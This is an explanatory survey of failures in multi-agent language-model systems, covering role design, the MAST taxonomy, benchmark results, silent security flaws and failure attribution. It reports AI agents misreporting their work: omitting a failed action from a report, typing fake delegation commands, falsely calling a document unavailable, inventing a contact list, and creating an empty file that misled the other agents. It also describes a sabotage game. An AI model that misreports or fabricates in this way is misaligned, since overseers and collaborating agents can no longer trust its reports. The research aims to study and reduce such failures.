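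The protocol has no standard field for a deadline, a budget, a success test or a penalty. Developers can put these in the extra data or in an extension, but they help only if the other agent's software supports them. Tasks also have no field for the larger task they belong to. If an agent in the middle of a task tree crashes, its contractors can't tell from the task record alone who else might need their results.

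The contractor reports its own status, so "completed" is the contractor's claim, much like the reports that Smyth and colleagues found misleading. The manager can see when the status last changed, but a task marked "working" may have stalled. The manager can ask to cancel a task, though the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

Contractors describe their own skills too, on an "agent card" that managers read when choosing whom to ask. Ghumare compares the examples on these cards to advertising copy. If a card has a digital signature, it helps a manager check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the agent does its work well.

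The protocol also treats the contractor as opaque, so the manager can't see its tools, memory or plans. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but the manager doesn't automatically get the log it would need to check whether the contractor opened every file.

### Does a contract only move the difficulty?

Contracts may not make delegation any easier, because someone still has to write good terms and check the results. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), a manager has to judge when to delegate, how to define each subtask, what background to provide, and how to combine the results. A manager that judges these badly will write bad contracts. If the manager is a language model, it may also be as overconfident about its terms as the contractor is about its abilities.

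The objection is weakest for budgets and deadlines. They are easy to write, and a monitor outside the agent can enforce them without anyone having to judge the work. A spending limit would have stopped the $47,000 loop even if neither agent had understood what was wrong.

Moving the difficulty can also help if checking a result is easier than producing it, as it is for a program that comes with tests. A manager doesn't have to foresee everything if it reviews the work often. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes a phone-operating system in which a manager agent gives another agent a subgoal and gets control back after at most twelve actions. The manager then reviews the progress and can issue new subgoals for anything still missing. A mistake in the terms therefore wastes a few actions instead of the whole task, though each review takes time and depends on the manager's judgement.

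These replies don't work as well when the purpose of a task is hard to test. A manager could split the flood report until every part passed a check and still miss the mislabelled flood cost, because that figure matched its source. Splitting also creates more contracts, any of which can fail. Tomašev and colleagues accept that negotiating and checking a contract may take more effort than a short, predictable task with little at stake is worth, and they suggest that agents do such tasks without one.

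## How role assignments fail in teams of language-model agents

An agent without a contract has to judge from its role what the others expect of it. A designer can give a language-model agent its role through its prompt, its tools, and its place in a workflow. These constrain the agent to different degrees.

### Roles in words and roles in software

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company that uses all three. Eleven agents work in six departments, including IT, human resources and engineering. The prompt for each of the eight operational agents gives the agent's name and email address, the systems it uses, some general rules and a one-line responsibility. For the IT service desk, that line is "Use itsm for ticket handling", where itsm is the system that stores IT tickets. The software does not enforce this line.

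Permissions are stricter than role assignments. The human resources agent sees the tools for personnel records, which are hidden from most other agents. Each agent also has its own identity token for each system, and a server rejects any call without a valid one. An agent that misreads its role therefore can't change records outside that role.

An agent's place in the workflow determines when it acts and whom it can reach. In this company, an agent starts work when a request arrives and can pass work only to colleagues for whom it has a delegation tool.

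| How the designer gives the role | What this prevents | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Whether to follow the description, and how to interpret it |
| Tools and permissions | Actions outside the role | Whether to do the work inside the role, and whether to pass on the rest |
| Place in the workflow | Acting out of turn, or contacting agents off the list | What to pass on, and whether it is complete |

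In the flood report, permissions could stop the writer from altering the archive, but they couldn't make the checker do its job. Permissions also separate roles only where the roles have different tools. In Yu and colleagues' company, the developer and the tester use the same code system, and all eight operational agents can send email and create calendar events. One of the eight specialises in such communication, but the other seven have all of its tools, so its role is defined only in words.

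### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known study of what goes wrong in such teams is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, March 2025, revised October 2025), which introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The study collected traces (full logs of what the agents wrote and did) from seven systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Some of these systems, such as ChatDev, imitate a software company with a chief executive, programmers and testers.

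Human experts built the list of failures by studying 150 traces closely. They tested it by having annotators label the same traces independently. Agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the larger collection. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77, and agreement on systems not used to build the list was 0.79.

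The percentages in the table come from the October version, which covers 1,642 traces. They are shares of all labelled failures, so 1.5% doesn't mean that 1.5% of runs had that failure.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
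| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
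| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

These figures come from agents that ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which their developers have since replaced. The mix of failures would also differ in other designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds no counterpart to repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations among agents that keep their own private context. These three failures make up about a fifth of MAST's total.

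The labels are less certain than a kappa of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three independent annotators practised on examples and then sorted failures into only four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on a scale related to kappa. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models used as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs. Some failures also fall between categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three of its own cases with the list, and one didn't match any single entry well. Small differences in the table, such as 0.85% versus 1.5%, may therefore mean little.

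### Does the trouble lie in what a role leaves unsaid?

Agents in these systems seldom disobeyed their roles. Failing to ask for clarification was more than four times as common, and incomplete or missing checks were more than five times as common. These figures suggest that agents follow their assigned roles but fail on matters the roles don't mention.

The table supports only a weaker version of this idea. The failures that most plausibly come from gaps in a role (failing to ask, withholding information, ignoring a colleague's input, and not checking) account for about 18% of the total. Adding every case in which an agent didn't recognise when to stop raises this to about 30%, but some of those agents may have overlooked a stopping rule in their prompt. The most common failures, such as repeating a step or acting against one's own reasoning, look more like mistakes in doing the work than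 gaps in how it was described.

The low figure for disobedience is also hard to interpret, because an agent can't disobey an instruction that nobody wrote. An agent whose role description says only "checker" breaks no rule when it fails to ask whether the damage estimates came from an official source. With a more detailed description, some of the failures now counted in other categories would count as disobedience, even if every agent behaved the same way.

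In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, a phone agent had read what form of username a login required but didn't tell the supervisor agent, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gave up. Both omissions happened because neither agent treated it as its job to raise the matter.

In ChatDev, the agent acting as chief product officer sometimes ended discussions that only the chief executive agent was supposed to end. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the prompts to make the hierarchy explicit and tested the change on 32 small programming tasks, using GPT-4o throughout. Success rose from 25% to 34.4%. In another version, work continued until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment, and success reached 40.6%. These gains amount to three and five extra tasks, so chance may explain part of them, and even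 the better version failed on most tasks.

### Eleven agents in a simulated company

A more recent test is EntCollabBench, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of 300 tasks set in their company. In workflow tasks, agents change records in the company's systems, for example by updating a ticket and scheduling a meeting about it. In approval tasks, specialists in finance, law and procurement decide whether a request complies with written policies. Some tasks of each type have several stages, each with its own starting agent and instructions. If one stage fails, all later stages count as failed.

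A task is passed only if every agent involved does its part. Three language models compare each agent's actions with a reference solution and the changes in the databases, then decide by majority vote whether the agent did its part. They agreed with human judges in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The benchmark also tested these three models, though none came first.

The table gives the percentage of complete tasks that each model passed when it played all the roles.

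| Model | Single-stage workflows | Multi-stage workflows | Single-stage approvals | Multi-stage approvals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 35.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.6 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 30.0 | 42.3 |
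| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.6 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.4 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.6 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 31.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19.4 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.9 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 23.8 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

Individual agents did much better than the teams. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the operational agents did their own part correctly about 89% of the time in single-stage workflows, but the team passed only 61% of those tasks. Yu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the main difficulty is coordination. But the gap alone doesn't show this. Their figures imply that a single-stage workflow involved four agents on average, and if each succeeds independently with probability 0.886, all four succeed with probability

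0.886⁴ ≈ 0.62

The team scored almost exactly this. GPT-5.4's results fit the same calculation. A team of agents that never had to coordinate would show the same gap.

Better evidence comes from how one agent's results changed with its place in the chain. The knowledge-base specialist, which maintains help articles, did its part correctly in 64% of cases across all models when it was the first agent to receive the task. This fell to 46% when another agent started the task, and was 34% when the human resources agent started it. The tasks also differed, so position may not explain the whole drop. Still, Yu and colleagues found that the specialist often failed because an earlier agent had sent it incomplete instructions, or none.

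### Three faults in passing work on

Yu and colleagues describe three ways delegation broke down, but they don't count how often each occurred. They had intended the agents to work out for themselves whom to involve, but their example workflow tasks explicitly name the next agent. This means the agents often failed to pass work on even when the instructions told them to.

Sometimes an agent didn't delegate at all. In one multi-stage task, a team running on Qwen3.5-122B had completed the first two stages. The third began with the communication specialist:

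1. Its instructions were to send an email, create a calendar event, and pass the rest of the work to the knowledge-base specialist, who had to update a human resources article.
2. It sent the email to the right people.
3. It created the calendar event correctly.
4. It then tried to update the article itself instead of asking its colleague.
5. It had no tools for human resources articles, so the update never happened and the whole task failed.

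The permissions worked as intended, since they stopped the specialist from editing a record outside its role. But they didn't cause it to hand the work over to the knowledge-base specialist. That agent acts only on request, so it couldn't detect that it should have received one.

In other cases, an agent delegated a task without the information its colleague needed. One agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to write an article but didn't include the text. When the specialist asked for it, the first agent ended its work instead of replying. An agent in the specialist's position can only ask for what is missing, and it depends on the delegating agent to answer.

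Agents also delegated in the wrong order. A developer agent asked the tester to change a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that didn't exist yet, so the tester couldn't do it. The developer later created the branch but didn't repeat the request. In another task, the developer created the tester's checklist file itself and then asked the tester to create it, which failed because the file already existed. This mistake was possible because both agents could write to the same code system.

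Conflicting instructions may have caused some of these failures. The designer told agents in their general prompts to "prioritize completing tasks independently" and to delegate only what exceeded their responsibilities, but also gave them tasks with explicit instructions to ask a colleague. Several of the missed handoffs were requests to the communication specialist. The judges recorded a missing delegation in these cases, but an agent that could send the email itself may have been following its general prompt instead of the task's instruction.

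### A duty to report, written in a prompt

The same prompts also require each operational agent to end with a fixed-form report listing what it has done, what it has left undone, and any errors. This requirement is close to the duty to inform that Jennings and Mamdani programmed into their agents.

In one published case, GPT-5.4's prompt required it to stop if a mandatory detail was missing and forbade it to ask the user for information. Its instructions mentioned two people, Alice Carter and Bob Davis, and asked for a ticket on behalf of "the former". The agent misread this as a name, searched the staff list for "Former Former", and found nobody. It then stopped, as its prompt required. It reported the missing name and listed everything it had left undone.

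In another case, GPT-5.4, acting as the communication specialist, tried to create an event in a calendar called "alice@techcorp.com", but the calendar's name was "alice-primary", and the system returned an error. The agent went on with the rest of the task and left the failed event out of its final report. An agent reading only that report would have had no reason to try again.

A MiniMax-M2.7 agent produced an even more misleading message when it had to ask two approval specialists for a review. It wrote that it would ask them, then typed text that looked like the commands but never executed them, so neither specialist received a request. Software could catch this more easily than a person reading the message, because the log contained no delegation.

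### Half-clear roles and the temptation to leave them

The conflicting instructions in Yu and colleagues' prompts fit a pattern that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated 15 risks in teams of agents, repeating every condition several times and changing only features of the interaction, such as who could communicate with whom or what the agents stood to gain.

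In one simulation of how agents divide work, agents duplicated each other's work when their instructions were ambiguous. Teams did well when the assignment was very clear, because the agents followed it, and when it was very open, because they adapted to each other. They did worst in between, where the agents' attempts to adapt conflicted with the parts of their roles that the instructions had fixed.

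For the flood report, a very clear assignment might give the searcher all documents from before 2020 and a second searcher the rest. A very open one might only ask both to cover the subject. A half-clear one might assign "official sources" to the first and "recent data" to the second. Both would then have reason to search for last year's official estimate, and neither could leave it to the other without departing from its role.

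This weakens the case for gradually adding detail to role descriptions. A designer who specifies a few duties but leaves the boundaries open could get a worse result than one who specifies almost nothing. Clear central assignment solved the problem in the simulation, but the designer there knew what work had to be divided. Even a clear assignment becomes partial when unforeseen work appears.

Another simulation had agents share rewards and penalised them for being idle, and some opportunistically took on work that belonged to others. This was sensible, since an agent with nothing to do in its own role would be penalised for waiting. The result is therefore better evidence of what penalising idleness does than of how firmly agents hold their roles in general. Huang and colleagues also found that agents with fixed roles tended to follow them too strictly, carrying on without stopping to ask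 when the situation had changed or the instructions were unclear.

These findings are compatible. When a role has clear duties but no procedure for exceptions, the agent has to choose between carrying on and improvising, and its incentives can affect its choice. Decades earlier, Jennings similarly criticized Werner's theory of roles for giving agents no way to reconsider. Huang and colleagues recommend pairing strict roles with explicit procedures for clarification and recovery.

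### Roles over days and weeks

Experiments like these are short, but the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has kept language-model agents running together for more than a year, starting with four agents and growing to 27. They pursue shared goals that last one to three weeks, such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich followed them as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Her observations had no control group, and the agents mostly had goals instead of standing jobs, so her account can suggest how roles might weaken over time but can't measure the effect.

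At the start of each session, an agent receives a prompt that describes who it is, its current goal and its tools, along with recent messages and its own memory file. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to that file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. A designer's description of a role would therefore stay the same in every session, while the agent would keep condensing its record of what it had done in that role.

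Kozobarich saw this compression lead agents to repeat work because their notes left out that they had done it. Agents also treated old conclusions as settled when their notes no longer recorded the doubts about them. A checker working from such notes would still know its role, but it might read that it had examined the draft thoroughly and see no sign that one table had never opened.

The Village did assign one real role. In a project to build a game, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the code by hiding a reference to an egg in it. Several agents played this role badly. Some announced in the group chat that they were saboteurs, and others were so inclined to be helpful that they could hardly bring themselves to sabotage the code. Few designers would want an agent to be a good saboteur, but the same resistance may affect any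 role that requires an agent to refuse, criticise and delay its colleagues, as a checker's does.

Agents were also poor at judging when their part was finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled with technical problems, repeatedly promised to make progress, and then stopped 80 minutes early. Agents also tended to finish for the day when they saw a colleague doing so. The project eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents, so software outside the agents now does some of the monitoring that a convention would require the agents to do themselves.

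### Will stronger models cure these faults?

The benchmark gives reason to expect better models to fail less often. Every model had the same prompts, tools and tasks, but scores ranged from 8% to 62%. The weakest models often failed before coordination became an issue, for example by listing their tools and then stopping. Many other mistakes, such as using the wrong name for a calendar, are the kind that developers routinely reduce from one model to the next. Kozobarich also expects better memory, tool use and reasoning to remove some of the most basic failures.

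She doubts that this will be enough, because more capable agents don't automatically make a better team. Cemri and colleagues agree, and their changes to ChatDev offer some support because they improved results with the same model. This shows that design matters for a given model, but not that a much better model would still need the improved design. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now too old to settle that question.

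Newer results are mixed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to runs of more recent models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Agents still often checked work incorrectly, especially in the runs that failed.

| Model | Incorrect checking in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

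The fault still occurs with models newer than those in the original study, but it was much rarer with one model than with another, so the choice of model may matter.

In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the larger of two related Qwen models completed more workflow stages than the smaller one (68 against 63 out of 120) but fewer whole tasks (6 against 9 out of 40). They attribute this to the larger model's weakness at the final handoff, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. The evidence that runs often fail at the final stage is more convincing because the pattern appears across models. In three-stage workflows, 61% of runs were still entirely correct after the second stage, but only 25% were after the third, which often combined communication with a last delegation.

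The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used 8.9 million tokens to pass one three-stage task, partly because its agents kept consulting each other and checking work already done. MiniMax-M2.7 used about 600,000 tokens and failed the same task. Repeated checking is a reasonable way to make up for unclear roles, but a team that has to do it on every task loses much of the benefit of dividing the work.

These scores date from May 2026, and later models may well do better. Progress is likely to be fastest where the instructions determine the right action, as they did when the communication specialist should have passed on the article. It is likely to be slower where the instructions conflict or leave a boundary open, because reading them more carefully won't supply the missing answer. An agent could ask for that answer, but it needs permission as well as the ability to ask. GPT-5.4 could have asked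 the user whom "the former" meant if its prompt had allowed the question.

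## How unchecked work spreads, and how its source is found

When GPT-5.4 couldn't work out whom "the former" meant, it stopped and listed what it had left undone, so the next agent could at least see that something was missing, as it could after a missed deadline. But if the searcher in the flood report delivers its newspaper estimates on time, the writer has no sign that anything is missing.

This is a silent failure, meaning missing or wrong work that raises no error and that other agents pass on as sound. It becomes harder to recognise as it moves between agents. The searcher's list still names a newspaper beside each estimate, but the writer may drop the names when turning the list into a paragraph. By the time the council reads the figure, three agents have handled it without objecting, so it looks better supported than when the searcher found it.

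### From an incomplete plan to an approved program

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for silent failures in code repair by giving 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems. Four of the systems use several agents, often in roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and three use one. Each task was either to replace an insecure example with secure code or to repair a known security flaw in an open-source project. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and 1,030 runs produced usable code.

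Code can pass its tests and still be insecure, for example because the tests supply only harmless input. Bai and colleagues therefore checked the code that had passed its functional checks with a scanner for insecure patterns and a scoring rule for how easily an attacker might exploit it. These tools flagged 252 runs. A manual review confirmed silent failures in 170 of them, which is about one in six of all usable runs. The true number may be higher, since the reviewers examined only flagged code.

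One task involved a program that opens files named by its users. Such a program must keep users inside a permitted folder, or they can read files that it was never meant to show. The flaw passed through three roles:

1. The planner split the task into reading the file and formatting the response. It left out the need to restrict users to a safe folder.
2. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder's address without checking where the result pointed.
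3. The reviewer checked that the program did everything it was supposed to do, and approved it.

The engineer and the reviewer each treated the previous agent's work as the definition of the task. The table shows where the flaw began in all 115 cases from multi-agent systems.

| Where the flaw began | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan left out a safeguard or led to a weak one | 31 |
| The design left out a safeguard or led to a weak one | 29 |
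| The design added a new flaw | 27 |
| The code, with no review afterwards | 20 |
| The code, in other cases | 6 |
| Patterns that involved a quality-assurance role | 2 |

In 87 of the 115 cases, the flaw began in the plan or design and then got past a reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Barrak, who studied a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Barrak found that a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

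Bai and colleagues counted only flaws that survived to the final code, so their figures can't show how often reviewers succeed. They traced each flaw to the earliest role whose output revealed it. Under this rule, flaws tend to be attributed to planners, since a plan that never mentions security counts as the origin even if a competent engineer would have added the safeguard. Two researchers agreed well on whether a case was a silent failure and of what type (a kappa of 0.71), but the study gives no agreement figure for where the flaw began.

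Silent failures were more common in systems that divided the work into roles, occurring in about 19% of runs with several agents and about 12% of runs with one. This isn't a fair test of dividing the work, because the tasks were not a representative sample and the systems differed in other ways. Part of the difference came from extra files, such as configuration templates, that MetaGPT and ChatDev produced. New flaws made up 36% of silent failures in systems with several agents, compared with 20% in single-agent systems.

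Weak safeguards were more exploitable on average than missing ones, scoring 17.7 against 10.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. In one case, an agent added a list of permitted commands but still ran them in a way that let an attacker insert others. A reviewer who checked only whether the code had a safeguard would have missed this flaw.

### When each agent has its own principal

The roles in a repair team work on the same program for the same principal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examines agents that act for different people or organisations and each hold information the others can't see. It covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from drafting legal documents to negotiating contracts. Each agent had its own documents, tools and passwords in a separate container and could communicate with the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok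 4.6.

No agent could complete a task alone, and each could look up the others in a directory, but the wording of the task mainly determined whether they made contact. Agents wrote to a colleague when the instructions named the documents that colleague held, and often didn't when the instructions left this out. The directory's length and descriptions also affected whether they made contact.

In one legal task, the lead agent had to draft a fee letter and noticed that it lacked a commitment letter. One of the three colleagues listed in the directory had the missing letter, but the lead contacted none of them and reported that it was "not available for review". The lead thus turned a visible gap into a false statement that a reader would have no reason to doubt. Their roles did not require the lead to search for documents or the colleague to offer them. A contract for the letter would have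 required one of them to contact the other.

Some leads did ask. One lead's instructions mentioned eight source documents, but its folder held only four, so it asked a colleague about the rest. The wording of a task therefore strongly influences whether a lead contacts a colleague, but doesn't fully determine it.

When agents exchanged information, they rarely questioned how the other had obtained it. In the study's traces, no agent fetched a source again or repeated a query to check a colleague's factual claim. In one scenario, an agent had to report the winner of the 2026 football World Cup, which was too recent to be in its model's training data. Its only colleague with web access tried a built-in browsing tool, found it blocked, and replied that it couldn't look anything up. It never tried the command line, which also gave it access to the web. The team scored zero. In another run, a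 colleague with the same access used the command line and found the answer.

The study concludes that no agent verifies a peer's claim on its own initiative, but its transcripts support a slightly narrower conclusion, since some agents repeated a colleague's calculations and others compared a claim with their own records. Many couldn't have fetched the source because the scenario made it private, although they could have asked for a quotation or consulted someone else. The researchers also relied on automated labelling for much of the analysis, so they may have missed some checks. They describe which failures occur but make no claims about how often.

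Noticing a mistake didn't always stop it either. In a simulated security incident, the lead shut off the wrong computer. An analyst told the lead that the evidence pointed to a different one, but the lead refused to change its decision. The analyst then entered the wrong computer in the official field of its own report, though its written explanation named the right one. A program that read only that field would have counted the two agents as agreeing. In a software release, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release engineer shipped it. Neither the analyst nor the security agent had the authority to stop the work.

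### Is a team only as reliable as its weakest member?

From the lack of checking, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* infers that a system is as reliable as its least reliable participant, unless the protocol or some other mechanism does the checking. Suppose the result needs correct work from every agent and nobody corrects a mistake. If agent i is right with probability pᵢ, then

P(the result is right) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

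If a team's result is right only when every agent is right, the team can't be right more often than its least reliable member, whether or not the agents' mistakes are related. For agents that are right 99%, 95% and 80% of the time, the limit is 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the team is right about 75% of the time.

The limit doesn't apply if the team doesn't need the weak member's work or if something corrects it. In one of the study's auctions, a deceptive bidder couldn't win because the rules awarded the item to the highest authorised bid. In another task, an automatic comparison rejected a result whose figures differed by too much. In both cases, the weakest participant did no damage even though the other agents hadn't checked its claims.

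The study doesn't test the inference directly, because it did not measure each agent's reliability separately and compare it with the team's. Some of its results seem to point the other way, since replacing the lead agent changed the scores considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. But the scores in the legal tasks mostly reward how much the final document covers, which favours long documents and can hide bad coordination. One lead's memo scored 0.95 out of 1 even though the lead filed it before the colleague with the main expert report had delivered its analysis.

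### How structure changes the spread

The harm a wrong result does can depend on who receives it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared team structures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) reports that in that comparison, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents but 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* treats this factor as the team's probability of failure divided by that of a single agent, and offers a model to explain it. Suppose n agents each do a different subtask, each makes a mistake with probability p, and any mistake that reaches the final output spoils it. Without a check, the factor is

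(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ≤ n

If a coordinator catches a share d of the mistakes, p falls to p(1 − d) and the limit becomes n(1 − d). If mistakes are rare, a coordinator would have to catch about 74% of them to lower the figure from 17.2 to 4.4.

The model fits the ratio between the two figures more easily than the figures themselves. Under the model, a team would need at least 18 agents to reach a factor of 17.2. A single agent would have to fail less than 6% of the time, because otherwise the team's probability of failure would exceed 100%. If Kim and colleagues' teams were smaller or their tasks harder, the 17.2 must measure something else, such as how many errors accumulate during a run.

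*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that a central coordinator is an advantage. It tracked what share of a team an error had reached over time, and fitted a model like those used for infectious diseases. Errors spread fastest through a hub, at a fitted rate of 0.67, compared with 0.37 in decentralised teams. The structure had less effect on the eventual reach, since by the end the error had reached all of the centralised team and 98% of the decentralised one.

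Both results can be right, because a coordinator can filter errors or spread them. If the searcher sends newspaper estimates to a coordinator that checks them, the mistake goes no further. If the coordinator accepts them, or makes a mistake of its own, every agent that takes instructions from it gets the same wrong information at once. Members of a decentralised team have more time to notice an error, but this helps only if one of them is checking for errors.

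### Why a second agent often makes the same mistake

One way to catch a wrong result is to have several agents do the same task and compare their answers. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) calls such a team "independent". Its three agents work on the same input without exchanging messages, and a fixed rule combines their answers. But in the model of error growth, independent agents each do a different part of the task. The table shows how much this difference matters for three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time.

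| How the three agents work | The team is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each does a different part, and every part must be right | 27.1% of the time |
| All do the same task and vote, and their mistakes are unrelated | 2.8% |
| All do the same task and vote, but something misleads all three in 8% of cases | 8.1% |

In the last row, each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but most of its mistakes have a cause that also affects the other agents, so voting removes hardly any of them. Voting may even do harm, because the council could treat unanimous agreement on a wrong answer as strong evidence that it is right.

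Agents built on the same model are likely to share such causes. They were trained on the same data and tend to misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Random variation in their output can correct an occasional slip, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. A retry has the same weakness, as the task tree calculation showed.

The code repair study offers some support. On 26 of the 150 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of security flaw, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 silent failures. On four of those tasks, six systems did. The systems organised their agents very differently, but they all used GPT-4o-mini. Bai and colleagues note that the systems also received the same task descriptions, so the shared model may not be the only cause.

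Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time.

Agents also influence each other when they discuss a question before voting. Several studies cited by Reid and colleagues found that language models tend to adopt the majority's answer. In one experiment, adding a single persuasive opponent to a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

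In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, running on models from more than one company, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared folder instead of replying that there was no such list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four searched for the contacts for four days, while people repeatedly told them there were none. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person intervened.

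The empty file spread a false belief without any agent having to state it, as a folder of unlabelled documents could in the flood report. Nothing in the file showed that Sonnet had made it to satisfy a request.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

To prevent a repeat, someone has to find where the mistake entered. Researchers call this failure attribution, and many test it with Who&When, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes the benchmark as containing 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each run with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. An attribution method has to reproduce both labels from the full record of the run.

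*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest critical one that caused the failure. In the file-reading program, that would be the planner's omission. The definition identifies one error per run, but it leaves out the engineer and the reviewer, either of whom could have prevented the harm. Improving the reviewer might be an easier way to fix the system.

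Finding the right agent is much easier than finding the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. If four agents take ten steps each, a random guess names the right agent 25% of the time but the right step only 2.5% of the time. A high score for identifying agents may therefore be of little use to a developer who needs to know which message to look at. *FALAT* also reports a more lenient score, which accepts a guess within one to five steps of the right one.

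Researchers have used language models to search the record for the source of an error by reading it all at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the part to search. *FALAT* instead follows the dependencies between steps. The AgenTracer system uses a small model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled errors.

Test conditions can make tracing look easier than it is. A method given the correct answer can look for the point where the run departed from it, but a real investigator often doesn't have that answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore withholds it in most of its experiments. *BLADE* (2026) does the same on a newer version of the benchmark, in which some failures arose naturally and researchers planted others. It also removes any information that would reveal where the planted errors are.

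Even under these conditions, the method starts with a run that is known to have failed. When a failure is silent, nobody knows it has happened. All 170 faulty programs in Bai and colleagues' study had passed their tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have had no reason to investigate. The runs in Who&When also came from GPT-4o, and newer models' errors may be less obvious.

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons why attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but too hard to interpret, or there may be no decisive step to find. The last happens when harm results from several actions that were each reasonable. For example, the searcher might round its estimates up to be cautious, the writer might choose the highest for the same reason, and the checker might allow small differences. The council would get a badly inflated figure even though no agent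 had made a decisive error, and a method that must always name one would wrongly blame one of these steps.

### What a record of contracts would add

A transcript shows what the agents did, but not always what they owed each other. Contracts could supply that standard. An investigator could start with the final result and work back through the task tree, asking two questions at each contract:

- Did the result meet the contract's terms?
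- Did those terms preserve what the contract above required?

If the searcher agreed to supply official estimates but delivered newspaper ones, the answer to the first question is no, and the investigator has found a breach. In the file-reading program, the engineer delivered what the plan asked for, but the planner had left out a safeguard that the original task needed, so the investigator finds the mistake only at the second question. If the agents had only role descriptions, the planner could say that security was the engineer's job, and the engineer could say that it had followed the plan.

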